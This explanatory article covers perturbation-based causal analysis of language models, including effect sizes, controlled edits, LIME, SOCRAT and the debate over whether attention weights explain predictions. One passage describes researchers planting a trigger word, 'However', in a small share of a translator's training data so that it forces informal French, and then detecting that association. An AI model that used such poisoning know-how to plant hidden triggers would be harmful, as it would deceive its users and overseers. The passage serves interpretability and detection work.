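# Causal and Counterfactual Analysis of Language Models by Perturbation and Influence Tracing

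## What changing an input can show about a language model

Causal and counterfactual analysis of language models is a group of experimental methods for finding out what a model's output depends on. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to compute the probability of each possible continuation of a given text. The experimenter changes one thing, such as a word of the input or a number inside the model, keeps everything else the same, and measures how the output changes. The deliberate change is called a *perturbation*, and the quantity measured before and after it is called the *readout*. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century method of difference: if an effect occurs in one case but not in another, and the two cases differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is at least part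 of the cause.

This method suits language models well because researchers can run the same model on two versions of a text, whereas they can't return a patient or an economy to the same starting point and try a different condition. Measuring the difference between the model's outputs is easy, and most of the difficulty lies in interpreting it.

### From text to probabilities

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through a single step of text generation. The model receives text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The *context* is the whole sequence of tokens that the model receives at that step: the user's prompt, any standing instructions or retrieved documents, and whatever the model has already generated. The context passes through a stack of *layers*, each of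 which turns one array of numbers into another, and the numbers that a layer produces for a given context are its *activations*. From the last activations the model computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score, z, is the token's *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The natural logarithm of that probability is the *log-probability*. It is 0 when the token is certain and falls below 0 as the token becomes less likely. *Sampling* means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. The program then adds the drawn token to the context and repeats the process. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the program takes the token with the highest score.

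The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. There are too many possible answers to list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. Experimenters therefore usually measure something narrow, such as the log-probability of one particular answer.

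Researchers' access to a model determines what they can read from it. Someone with the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) can run it locally, read every log-probability and overwrite activations, while someone with query access can only send text and see what comes back. Some providers offer access between these two levels. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that some return log-probabilities for the top-ranked tokens, with a cutoff that varies by provider and can be as low as five tokens. Where an interface returns no log-probabilities, *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) estimates a token's probability by sampling from the same context many times and counting how often the token appears.

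### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Suppose a model reads CVs and answers "accept" or "reject". Someone reviews a thousand of its past decisions and finds that it accepted CVs mentioning a certain certificate more often than the others. This is an *association*, meaning that a feature of the input tends to occur together with an output. It doesn't show whether the certificate affected the decisions, because people who hold it may also have more experience, and the model may be responding to the experience.

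Deleting the sentence about the certificate and running the model on both versions is an *intervention*, because the experimenter sets one variable to a chosen value and overrides its usual causes. Experience is the same in both versions, so it can no longer explain a difference in the answers.

The *counterfactual* question is about a case that has already happened. On Monday the model rejected one applicant. Would it have accepted her then if her CV had mentioned the certificate? Everything the change does not affect has to stay as it was, and on one view that includes the result of the random draw.

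The computer scientist Judea Pearl ordered these questions as the rungs of a ladder. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that language model researchers often describe evidence from one rung as if it came from a higher one. Their running example is refusal. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. An earlier layer may encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that the intervention works on the prompts tested, but not that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the result will hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt built to get round refusals).

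Stating the counterfactual question exactly takes a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that says how each variable follows from its causes and from random noise. For the screening case it could look like this:

- experience = f₁(U₁)
- certificate = f₂(experience, U₂)
- text of the CV = f₃(experience, certificate, U₃)
- answer = f₄(text, U₄)

The U terms are the noise, or whatever the equations leave unexplained: the applicant's history, her writing style, and the random draw that picked the model's answer. An intervention replaces one of the equations. To compute a counterfactual, one first infers which noise values fit what actually happened, then replaces the equation and recomputes everything downstream with those same noise values. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a CV-screening dataset this way in *LIBERTy*. A language model writes each CV from a list of attributes,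 a text template and a persona, and the counterfactual CV keeps the template and persona while one attribute changes.

Under these equations, a phrase like "the same CV with less experience" is ambiguous. It could mean the finished CV with the words about experience deleted, which changes only the text. It could also mean the CV the applicant would have if she had less experience. In that case the input to the second equation changes too, so she may also lack the certificate, and the new text will reflect both differences. The resulting change in the model's prediction is a concept effect, and it can differ a good deal from the effect of deleting the words.

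Researchers disagree about whether simply rerunning a language model on a changed prompt can answer a counterfactual question. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) argue that it can't, because two structural models can agree about the results of every intervention and still give different counterfactuals. One therefore has to specify how the sampling works and reuse the same random draws in the changed run. Beckers (2025) replies in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that this mistakes an implementation detail for part of the model. If the draw is truly random, as it is under the intended interpretation of a language model, the answer to one prompt carries no information about what the draw would have been for another. Running the changed prompt once therefore gives a counterfactual output, and running it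 many times gives the distribution of these outputs.

The two sides agree about temperature zero, where the output is approximately a function of the prompt. The dispute also doesn't matter when the readout is a probability instead of a sampled word. The context fixes the probability of "accept", apart from small rounding effects, so there is no random draw to hold constant.

### The size of an effect

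Write R(x) for the readout on the original input x, and R(x′) for the readout on the changed version. The effect of the perturbation is

effect = R(x) − R(x′)

A positive effect means that the original material raised the readout. The order of subtraction is a convention, and Toker and colleagues subtract the original from the changed version, so their signs are reversed. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses the order given here, with the log-probability of the model's whole response as the readout.

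In an invented example, the screening model accepts a CV with probability 0.80. Removing the sentence about the certificate lowers this to 0.50. Restoring that sentence and changing the name at the top gives 0.78. One can report these values as probabilities or as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Version of the CV | Probability of "accept" | Log-odds | Effect in probability | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
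| Original | 0.80 | 1.39 | | |
| Without the certificate sentence | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| With another name | 0.78 | 1.27 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Log-odds are useful here because they show how far the change moved the difference between the model's scores, before the softmax converts those scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. If "accept" and "reject" are the only two possible answers, the softmax denominator cancels and the log-odds are exactly the logit of "accept" minus the logit of "reject".

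Both scales rank the certificate far above the name here, but they can disagree sharply when the probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose that changing the name on a much stronger CV lowered the probability from 0.99 to 0.97. The effect in probability would again be 0.02, but the effect in log-odds would be 1.12, nearly as large as that of the certificate. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999%, a change of less than one percentage point, requires its logit to rise by 9.22. Probability is the more useful scale for an applicant who wants to know her chances, but a researcher who uses it to measure how strongly some part of the model pushes towards an answer will miss large pushes.

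Researchers currently use both kinds of readout. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports shifts in the difference between the probabilities of "True" and "False", and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a log-odds ratio. Their effect sizes cannot be compared directly.

### When a change alters the decision

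An input is *decision-critical* if changing it alters the decision. Suppose the employer interviews everyone whose CV scores at least 0.60. Deleting the certificate sentence lowers the applicant's score below 0.60, but changing her name does not, so of the two, only the sentence is decision-critical.

Some studies measure both whether a model's answer changes and how large the effect is. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (2022) records whether the model's predicted answer to an arithmetic problem changes, and separately how much the probability of the correct answer changes. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports "logit flips", the share of cases in which an intervention reverses which of two answers scores higher, and the average logit difference, which also reflects shifts too small to reverse the order.

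Whether a sentence is decision-critical depends on more than the sentence itself, as slight changes to the screening example show.

Suppose the experimenter replaces the certificate with a similar one from another issuer instead of deleting it, and the probability is 0.74. The applicant still gets her interview, so the sentence is not decision-critical under this replacement, although it was under deletion. Similarly, 0.78 is the result for only one other name, and a third name might give a different result.

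Which inputs are critical also depends on the readout, which here includes the employer's rule. The certificate stops being critical if the bar is 0.45, and the name becomes critical if the bar is 0.79, even though its effect is only 0.02.

Suppose the certificate also appears in a list of qualifications on the second page of the CV, and one mention affects the model as much as two. Deleting either mention alone leaves the probability at 0.80, but deleting both lowers it to 0.50. An experimenter who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither mention matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses this problem through a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it. The simplest counterfactual test asks whether the effect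 would still have occurred without the supposed cause, and by that test neither rock broke the bottle. The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the test its modern form, held that passing it is sufficient but not necessary for being a cause.

Mueller is concerned with parts inside the network, and he grants that nobody had yet demonstrated this exact pattern there in large language models, where the effects of several parts usually add up. It seems clear to me that the concern applies to prompts, since ordinary documents repeat themselves all the time. So if removing one part of a prompt changes the decision, that is good evidence that the part matters in this context, but if nothing changes, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

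Covert and colleagues found that the results of 26 published explanation methods also depend on the experimenter's choices. Each method combines a way of removing parts of the input, a model behaviour to measure, and a way of condensing the results into one score per part. Two methods that differ in any of these can give different scores for the same model and input even when neither contains an error.

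### What makes a perturbation controlled

The comparison depends on changing only one thing, which is hard to do with text. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) applied several kinds of edit to inputs for GPT-2, a small early language model. Typos, synonyms and other replacements of words or characters also changed how the text split into tokens and the positions of later tokens, so the measured changes inside the model combined all these effects. Deleting the certificate sentence likewise shortens the CV and moves up everything after it. One remedy is a matched comparison, such as deleting an equally long sentence about hobbies from the same place. The paper similarly used random replacements at the same positions as a comparison for token replacements chosen because they harmed the model's predictions.

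The visible prompt may also be only part of the context. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a system that retrieves documents or keeps a memory can assemble a different context for the same request, so the experimenter has to keep the retrieved documents and memory fixed before making any comparison.

The changed text should also stay natural. A CV with a gap in the middle of a paragraph is unlike most of the model's training text, so the gap itself may affect the response. Shilpika and colleagues avoid gaps by averaging over every token that could replace the removed one, weighting each by its probability given the rest of the prompt. Covert and colleagues defend this general approach as the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability. However, the average describes a CV with typical content in that place, and an applicant who has no certificate would normally write nothing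 there. Deleting the mention of the certificate and smoothing the surrounding sentences represents her case better.

Finally, the experimenter has to know how much the readout varies when the input stays the same. Suppose the screening model can only be queried and returns only "accept" or "reject". After 100 runs on each version of the input, the standard error of the difference between the two acceptance rates is about 0.06. That is small enough to detect the certificate's effect of 0.30 but not the name's effect of 0.02. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 3,300 runs per version.

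*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a test for free-text answers that requires only queries to the model. The test samples several answers to the original prompt and several to the changed prompt. It then scores how similar in meaning the original answers are to each other, and how similar they are to the answers to the changed prompt. The distance between these two sets of scores is the effect size. To estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance at least as large, the test repeatedly shuffles all the answers together and splits them into two random groups. If the test finds no difference, the answers may still differ in ways the similarity score does not detect.

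Reading the probabilities directly removes the sampling noise, but some variation remains. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order depends partly on which other requests the hardware is processing at the time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this can change the output even at temperature zero, when two tokens have nearly equal scores. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions repeatedly on four models with 8 to 12 billion weights, while varying the other requests processed alongside them. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 changed far less. Both 0.80 and 0.78 fall in the unstable range, so before attributing the 0.02 difference to the name, a researcher should run the unchanged CV several times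 and measure how much its probability varies.

### Where one can intervene

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish three possible sources of a model's output, namely the input, the training data and the model's internal components, and observe that researchers use much the same techniques to study all three. Researchers can change single words or a whole concept in the input. During generation, they can change the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, or hold the random draws fixed while changing something else. Inside the model, activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another, which requires access to the weights. Intervening on the training data takes the most computation, because the direct experiment is to remove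 one example and retrain the model.

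## Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's method for explaining a model by querying it

In 2017, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola published a method for explaining a single output of a text-generating system. The experimenter runs the system on many variants of the input and infers from the results which words of the output depend on which words of the input. This requires only query access to the system. The method extends LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) for systems whose output is a single number.

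### LIME

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a probability of 0.9 of being positive. LIME deletes random sets of words from the review, runs the classifier on each shortened text and records the new probability. It then fits a *surrogate model*, a simple formula that imitates the classifier's behaviour near this one review:

g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + wₙz′ₙ

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if word i is still in the text and 0 if it is gone, and the weight wᵢ is the word's attribution score. LIME chooses the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

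Σ exp(−D(x, z)² / s²) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the shortened texts z, and f(z) is the classifier's probability for each. D(x, z) is the distance between a shortened text and the original x, and s sets how quickly a text's influence falls as that distance grows. A text with two words missing therefore counts for more than a text with half its words missing. LIME also allows only a few nonzero weights, such as ten, so that a person can understand the result.

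Deleting several words at once helps with cases like the CV that mentions a certificate twice, where removing either mention alone has no effect. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on review classifiers that they had restricted to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, because a single removal often left the prediction unchanged.

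LIME also exposed bad classifiers. One classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. Its LIME explanations gave weight to "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on ordinary web pages about the two subjects. In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

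Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear surrogate can fail if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. Translation poses a more basic problem because f has to return one number. LIME explains each class separately when a classifier has several, but a translation system has no short list of classes. An experimenter with access to probabilities could use the log-probability of the whole translation as the readout, but this would show only which English words mattered to the translation, not which German words each of them affected. The random deletions are also a problem because they often leave a sentence that is no longer natural text.

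### How SOCRAT builds an explanation

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) addressed both problems in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*. Their method, SOCRAT ("structured-output causal rationalizer"), explains a translation as a set of groups, each containing some input words and the output words that seem to depend on them.

SOCRAT generates variants of the input with a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns a sentence into a normal distribution over lists of numbers. SOCRAT draws lists at random from it, and the decoder turns each list back into a sentence. Training such a pair makes neighbouring lists decode to similar sentences. An ordinary autoencoder lacks this property, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola expected that it would probably fail here, because a small change to a list could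 produce an unrelated sentence. They trained their variational autoencoder on 10 million English sentences.

A scaling factor on the spread controls how much the variants differ from the original sentence. For "Students said they looked forward to his class", Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's supplement lists samples including "Students said they looked forward to his history" and "Producers said they looked forward to his cities". With larger scaling factors, the decoder produced strings such as "What having they : visit to his language ?"

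The black box then translates every variant. SOCRAT adds the original sentence and its translation to the collection, and fits a separate logistic regression for each word yⱼ of the original translation:

P(yⱼ appears in the new translation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ⱼφ₁ + θ₂ⱼφ₂ + … + θₙⱼφₙ)))

The value φᵢ is 1 if word i of the original input is present in the variant and 0 otherwise. The coefficient θᵢⱼ estimates how much output word j depends on input word i. If it is large and positive, the output word tends to appear when the input word is present and disappear when it is absent, with the other original words held fixed.

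In an invented example, SOCRAT uses 50 variants of "However, you might think this is good" to explain an English-to-French translator. In French, "tu" is the informal word for "you". "However" appears in 20 of the variants.

| Variants | Translations with "tu" | Translations without "tu" | Odds of "tu" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "However" present | 18 | 2 | 9 | 2.20 |
| "However" absent | 6 | 24 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

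The difference in log-odds is about 3.58, so the odds of "tu" are 36 times as high with "However" as without it. If "However" were the only input word in the regression, its coefficient would be 3.58. The example also needs an intercept, a constant of −1.39 that sets the log-odds when "However" is absent. The regression that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola print has no intercept, so the log-odds without "However" would be 0, which gives "tu" a probability of one half instead of the observed 6 in 30. In a full sentence, the coefficients of the other words have to make up for the missing intercept.

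Fifty variants give only a rough estimate of the coefficient. Its standard error in the example is about 0.87, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 1.9 to 5.3. SOCRAT obtains such intervals with a Bayesian version of logistic regression. It starts with the same normal distribution for every coefficient, with a mean above zero, and the data then shift and narrow that distribution. In short runs, if the variants carry little information about a pair of words, the estimate stays near the positive starting value and the pair appears to be linked.

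### Cutting the graph into groups

The coefficients form a *bipartite graph*, with input words on one side, output words on the other, and an edge of weight θᵢⱼ between each input word i and output word j. Ten words on each side give 100 edges, which is too many to take in, so SOCRAT divides the graph into groups by cutting edges with as little total weight as possible.

Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if input word i and output word j end up in different groups and 0 if they stay together. Without uncertainty, the task would be to minimise Σ θᵢⱼcᵢⱼ, the total weight of the cut edges. SOCRAT follows a robust formulation by Neng Fan and colleagues, in which each weight is an interval θᵢⱼ ± δᵢⱼ, and minimises

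Σ θᵢⱼcᵢⱼ + max over S of Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈S δᵢⱼcᵢⱼ

where S is any set of at most Γ edges. The added term is a worst case. It supposes that up to Γ of the weights really lie at the top of their intervals, and it picks the ones that would make the chosen cut most expensive. (If Γ isn't a whole number, one more edge moves part of the way.) Further constraints put every word in exactly one group and keep the groups within set sizes.

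The parameter Γ controls how much SOCRAT allows for uncertainty in the edge weights when it chooses a cut. Suppose two candidate cuts each sever a single edge, one with weight 1.0 ± 2.0 and the other with weight 1.5 ± 0.2. With Γ = 0, SOCRAT ignores the uncertainty and severs the edge estimated at 1.0. With Γ = 1, it compares the worst cases, 3.0 and 1.7, and severs the edge estimated at 1.5. Finding the best cut can take very long on large graphs, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accepted approximate solutions and set a two-minute limit, which their experiments never reached.

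Finally SOCRAT ranks the groups:

importance of group k = −Σ θᵢⱼ over the edges that connect group k to the rest of the graph

The method ranks a group of words high if little weight connects it to words outside the group, on the reasoning that such a group is a self-contained piece of explanation. A high rank doesn't imply a strong influence, because a group whose words barely affect each other or anything else would also rank high. A reader therefore has to look at the coefficients inside a group as well as its rank.

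### The experiments

The experiments used systems from 2017 or earlier, and the findings about those systems are now of historical interest. SOCRAT itself makes no assumptions about the black box's internals.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested SOCRAT on a black box whose workings they knew, a dictionary of about 130,000 English words with their pronunciations. The entry for "vowels", for example, is V AW1 AH0 L Z. The task was to find which letters produce which sounds. For each word, they used random dictionary words within two letter edits as variants, instead of generating variants with the autoencoder. They linked letters to sounds by hand for 100 entries and compared the results by *alignment error rate*, which rises with the number of missing and wrong links. The version of SOCRAT that takes uncertainty into account had an error rate within about ten points of that of a leading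 alignment system trained on the full dictionary. This is the strongest test in the paper because the correct links are known and SOCRAT used only a small neighbourhood of each word.

The next test used three English-to-German translators: Microsoft's Azure service, a neural translation system and a native speaker of German. Each translated 100 variants of the same sentences. For "Students said they looked forward to his class", the three translations differed, but for all three SOCRAT's groups mostly followed the two phrases of the sentence, and the top-ranked group contained the subject. The coefficients were higher overall for the human. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that this reflects more coherent translation, possibly because the human, unlike the two machines, remembered earlier sentences. If memory is the reason, the human's coefficients are not comparable with the others, because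 a person who has just translated a sentence will tend to reuse the same words for its variants.

They also looked inside the neural system at its *attention weights*, the numbers that set how much each input word contributes at each step of the output. The groups in the attention weights broadly matched SOCRAT's groups for the example sentence. SOCRAT found weaker dependence on small words such as "to" and "for". It also traced a placeholder for an unknown word in the translation back to "appeals" in the source.

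Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then tested a deliberately weak dialogue model, which had only two layers and no tuning and was trained on about 14 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Most of its replies were short and repetitive, but some seemed sensible. To "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" it replied "I don't know". Using SOCRAT with 50 variants of the question, they found that little apart from "What" and "you" affected the reply. They concluded that the model had probably memorised a connection between question words and stock answers, but checking this would require examining the training data.

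In the fourth experiment, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola planted a false association in the training data and tried to recover it. They took about 6,000 English–French sentence pairs with informal French, added "However" to the start of the English, and mixed them with a million pairs whose English side did not contain the word. The altered pairs made up only about 0.6% of the data, but "However" always appeared with informal French. The trained translator rendered "However, you might think this is good" with "Tu peux", the informal form. With 50 variants, SOCRAT reported that "tu" and "peux" depended strongly on "However", and that a second "tu" later in the translation did not depend on "you". But the printed regression records only whether a word occurs somewhere in the translation, so it can't distinguish one "tu" from another. The attention weights also pointed to "However". When they removed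 "However" and translated the sentence again, the French became formal.

The last experiment looked for a bias that nobody had planted. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave Azure's translation service short English sentences that leave a person's gender open but whose French translations must specify it. The service tended to use masculine forms for doctors, professors and people described as smart or talented, and feminine forms for dancers described as charming or compassionate. SOCRAT found strong links from "charming" to *danseuse* (a female dancer) and from "doctor" to *ce* (the masculine "this"), and much weaker cross-links in a plural sentence that needed no choice of gender. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that grammar doesn't explain the strength of the two links. That is doubtful for "doctor", because *médecin* is traditionally a masculine noun even when the doctor is a woman, and *ce*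 agrees with it. The link from "charming" to *danseuse* is better evidence of a stereotype, because the masculine *danseur* was equally available. A direct test would change only the adjective, as later studies of concept-level bias do.

### Whether the dependencies are causal

SOCRAT intervenes on the input, which provides stronger evidence than searching for associations in old translations. The autoencoder produces the variants without information about the translator, so the translator can't influence which variants it receives.

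However, SOCRAT perturbs whole sentences but estimates coefficients for single words. In the invented example, suppose the autoencoder drops "you" every time it drops "However". The two words then appear in the same variants, so the translations can't show which of them produced "tu". Any two coefficients that add up to 3.58 fit equally well. Because SOCRAT starts from the same assumption about every word, it would give each about 1.79, even if "However" alone produced "tu". When words drop out together often but not always, the regression can separate them, but with wider intervals.

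More data will not remove every such confusion. The regression has variables only for the original words, so it can't represent words that the autoencoder adds. Suppose that many variants without "However" begin with "Sir" instead, and that "Sir" causes the translator to output the formal "vous". The regression would then attribute the loss of "tu" to the absence of "However". Changes in word order, which the autoencoder also makes, can cause the same error. The regression also adds up the contributions of the words on the log-odds scale. If "tu" appears only when two words occur together, a sum of separate effects can't represent that, and the coefficients will depend on how often the autoencoder kept both.

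So θᵢⱼ is best read as an estimate of a word's contribution under the particular mix of changes that the autoencoder makes. It is useful for finding candidates for a controlled test. In the planted association example, SOCRAT singled out "However". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then deleted that word, left the rest of the sentence unchanged, and confirmed its effect on the register for that sentence. The deletion is a cleaner causal experiment than the graph, and the only one of its kind that they describe. They needed just one extra query because SOCRAT had already identified the word to remove.

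### Attention weights as a yardstick

Outside the dictionary test, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judged SOCRAT's explanations mostly by eye. They checked whether the groups made sense and whether the groups resembled the attention weights, which they described as a glimpse of the system's true dependencies on its input. Two years later, researchers were debating whether attention weights show those dependencies.

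An attention component gives each input position t a positive weight αₜ, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies the network's internal state hₜ at each position by the weight and passes on the sum, Σ αₜhₜ. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether a large weight means that the word mattered. They reasoned that if it does, attention should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They trained recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

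Jain and Wallace compared attention with *leave-one-out* scores, which record how much the prediction changes when one word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across the datasets. Gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly, agreed with leave-one-out scores better than attention did. Jain and Wallace then left each trained network unchanged and searched for different attention weights that gave the same prediction. One network classified a film review as negative while attending mainly to the word "waste", and its prediction stayed the same with weights that emphasized "was" instead.

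Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing them by hand for each text gives weights that no trained model would produce. And even if a prediction can be reached in several ways, the weights may still describe the one this model uses, so attention could be *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

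They supported this with experiments on binary classification. Forcing the attention to be uniform hardly hurt performance on two news datasets (F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so those datasets are poor tests of attention. They also trained adversarial models to imitate the original predictions with attention as different as possible. These models succeeded, but their weights differed less from the originals than those that Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they used the weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews it reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words were useful. However, on one of the four datasets, a set of hospital records on anaemia,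 the adversarial weights did as well as the originals.

The argument continued without being settled. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that one can't tell whether a very different set of attention weights is a trick or a legitimate alternative without knowing which explanations are plausible for the dataset. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training failed to produce different weights for question answering and inference tasks.

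Both sides accept that attention agrees only weakly with the effect of removing words. If this also holds for translation, SOCRAT's resemblance to attention is weak evidence that it has found what the output depends on. Neither pair tested translation, however. Jain and Wallace left it out because researchers did not usually stress interpretability there, and Wiegreffe and Pinter left it to future work. Attention and gradients agreed much more closely, from 0.48 to 0.84, in simple networks that process each word separately. In a recurrent network, the state at one word already contains information about its neighbours, so the attention weight there doesn't apply to that word alone.

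### Later tests on translation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with three other methods on translation systems. Two use gradients. The third, *prediction difference*, replaces one word's internal representation with zeros and measures how much the probability of the next output word falls.

Each method had to name the most relevant source word and the most relevant earlier word of the translation. Li and colleagues then trained a small separate network to guess the translator's next word from those words alone. If a method has picked out the words that the translator relies on, the guesses should be good. They measured this by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the network is still choosing between, so lower is better. They also measured how well each method matched the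 links that human annotators had drawn between words of the source and words of the translation. These are their results for a Chinese-to-English system:

| Method | Perplexity | Alignment error against human links (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 7.7 | 32.7 |
| Gradient norm | 16.5 | 49.3 |
| Attention | 27.3 | 42.1 |
| Weighted gradient | 263.5 | 79.2 |

Prediction difference came first on both measures and had the lowest perplexity in every language pair tested. So blanking a single word, one of the simplest perturbations, predicted the translator's behaviour better than its own attention weights did. The two measures give different results for attention and gradient norm because an explanation can match human judgments of which words correspond without matching what the model uses. The same caution applies to SOCRAT's dictionary test, which compared its output with hand-drawn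 links, although human judgments and the model's behaviour have less room to differ with a pronunciation dictionary.

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, looked for the smallest set of words from which the model would still make the same prediction. Their greedy search starts with no words and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the predicted word. One test joined two unrelated sentences and their translations, so that an explanation of one translation should not include words from the other pair. The greedy search's explanations included an average of 0.12 source words from the wrong pair, against 0.40 for gradient norms and 0.58 for attention averaged over all layers. On 500 German–English sentence pairs in which people had linked the matching words, the search had an alignment error of 0.78, against 0.82 for both gradient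 norms and averaged attention. The first source word chosen was correct slightly more often with averaged attention (66%) than with the greedy search (64%). Vafa and colleagues had first trained the translator further on texts with random words missing so that it could handle fragments, so the explanations describe this adjusted model.

Both studies cite SOCRAT, but neither tested it, so they don't show whether its regressions on variants with many words changed find more than removing one word at a time would. Vafa and colleagues say that SOCRAT and LIME take a lot of computation because each needs a new surrogate for every input region. Later researchers applied the surrogate idea to long prompts, with most of the weights set to zero.

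### How stable an explanation is

A year after SOCRAT, the same two researchers examined methods of this kind more critically. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that inputs which are nearly the same, and which the model treats nearly the same, should get similar explanations. They measured how far an explanation moves relative to the change in the input:

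L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of attribution scores for input x, and the bars denote distance. If a change of size 0.01 in the input shifts the scores by 0.5, the ratio is 50. L(x), called a local Lipschitz constant, is the largest such ratio in a small neighbourhood of x. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead took the maximum over similar examples in the test set. No value counts as good in itself, so they used the measure to compare methods.

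They tested seven methods on tables, handwritten digits and photographs. These included LIME and SHAP, which averages the effect of including a feature over all combinations of the other features, but not SOCRAT. On simple two-dimensional data, the explanations from LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier but changed considerably between neighbouring points for a neural network. On handwritten digits, slight noise affected all the methods, LIME most of all. In one photograph of a dog, a mostly invisible change left the predicted breed the same and moved its probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet a gradient-based explanation looked completely different. Overall, methods that perturb the input were less stable than those that use gradients. The search for the worst case was shorter for LIME and SHAP, with 40 evaluations against 200 for the others, so it is more likely to have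 understated their instability than exaggerated it.

Part of LIME's instability comes from random sampling rather than from the change in the input. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because it samples a new set of variants on every call. Two runs on the same input already differ, and dividing that difference by a tiny distance gives a large ratio. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) studies uncertainty within LIME in its own right. SOCRAT also draws random variants, but only 50 or 100 per sentence, compared with the 15,000 that Ribeiro and colleagues used in their simulated tests of LIME. SOCRAT's intervals reflect some of the resulting uncertainty, but a careful user would still run it several times on the same sentence and keep only the links that recur.

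Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't. Their example is an image classifier that responds partly to background noise. Someone debugging the classifier needs to know about the noise, so the explanation should change whenever the classifier's use of it does. An explanation that keeps to the stable features is more useful to someone who wants to understand the subject of the pictures, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought it might then have to be more stable than the model.

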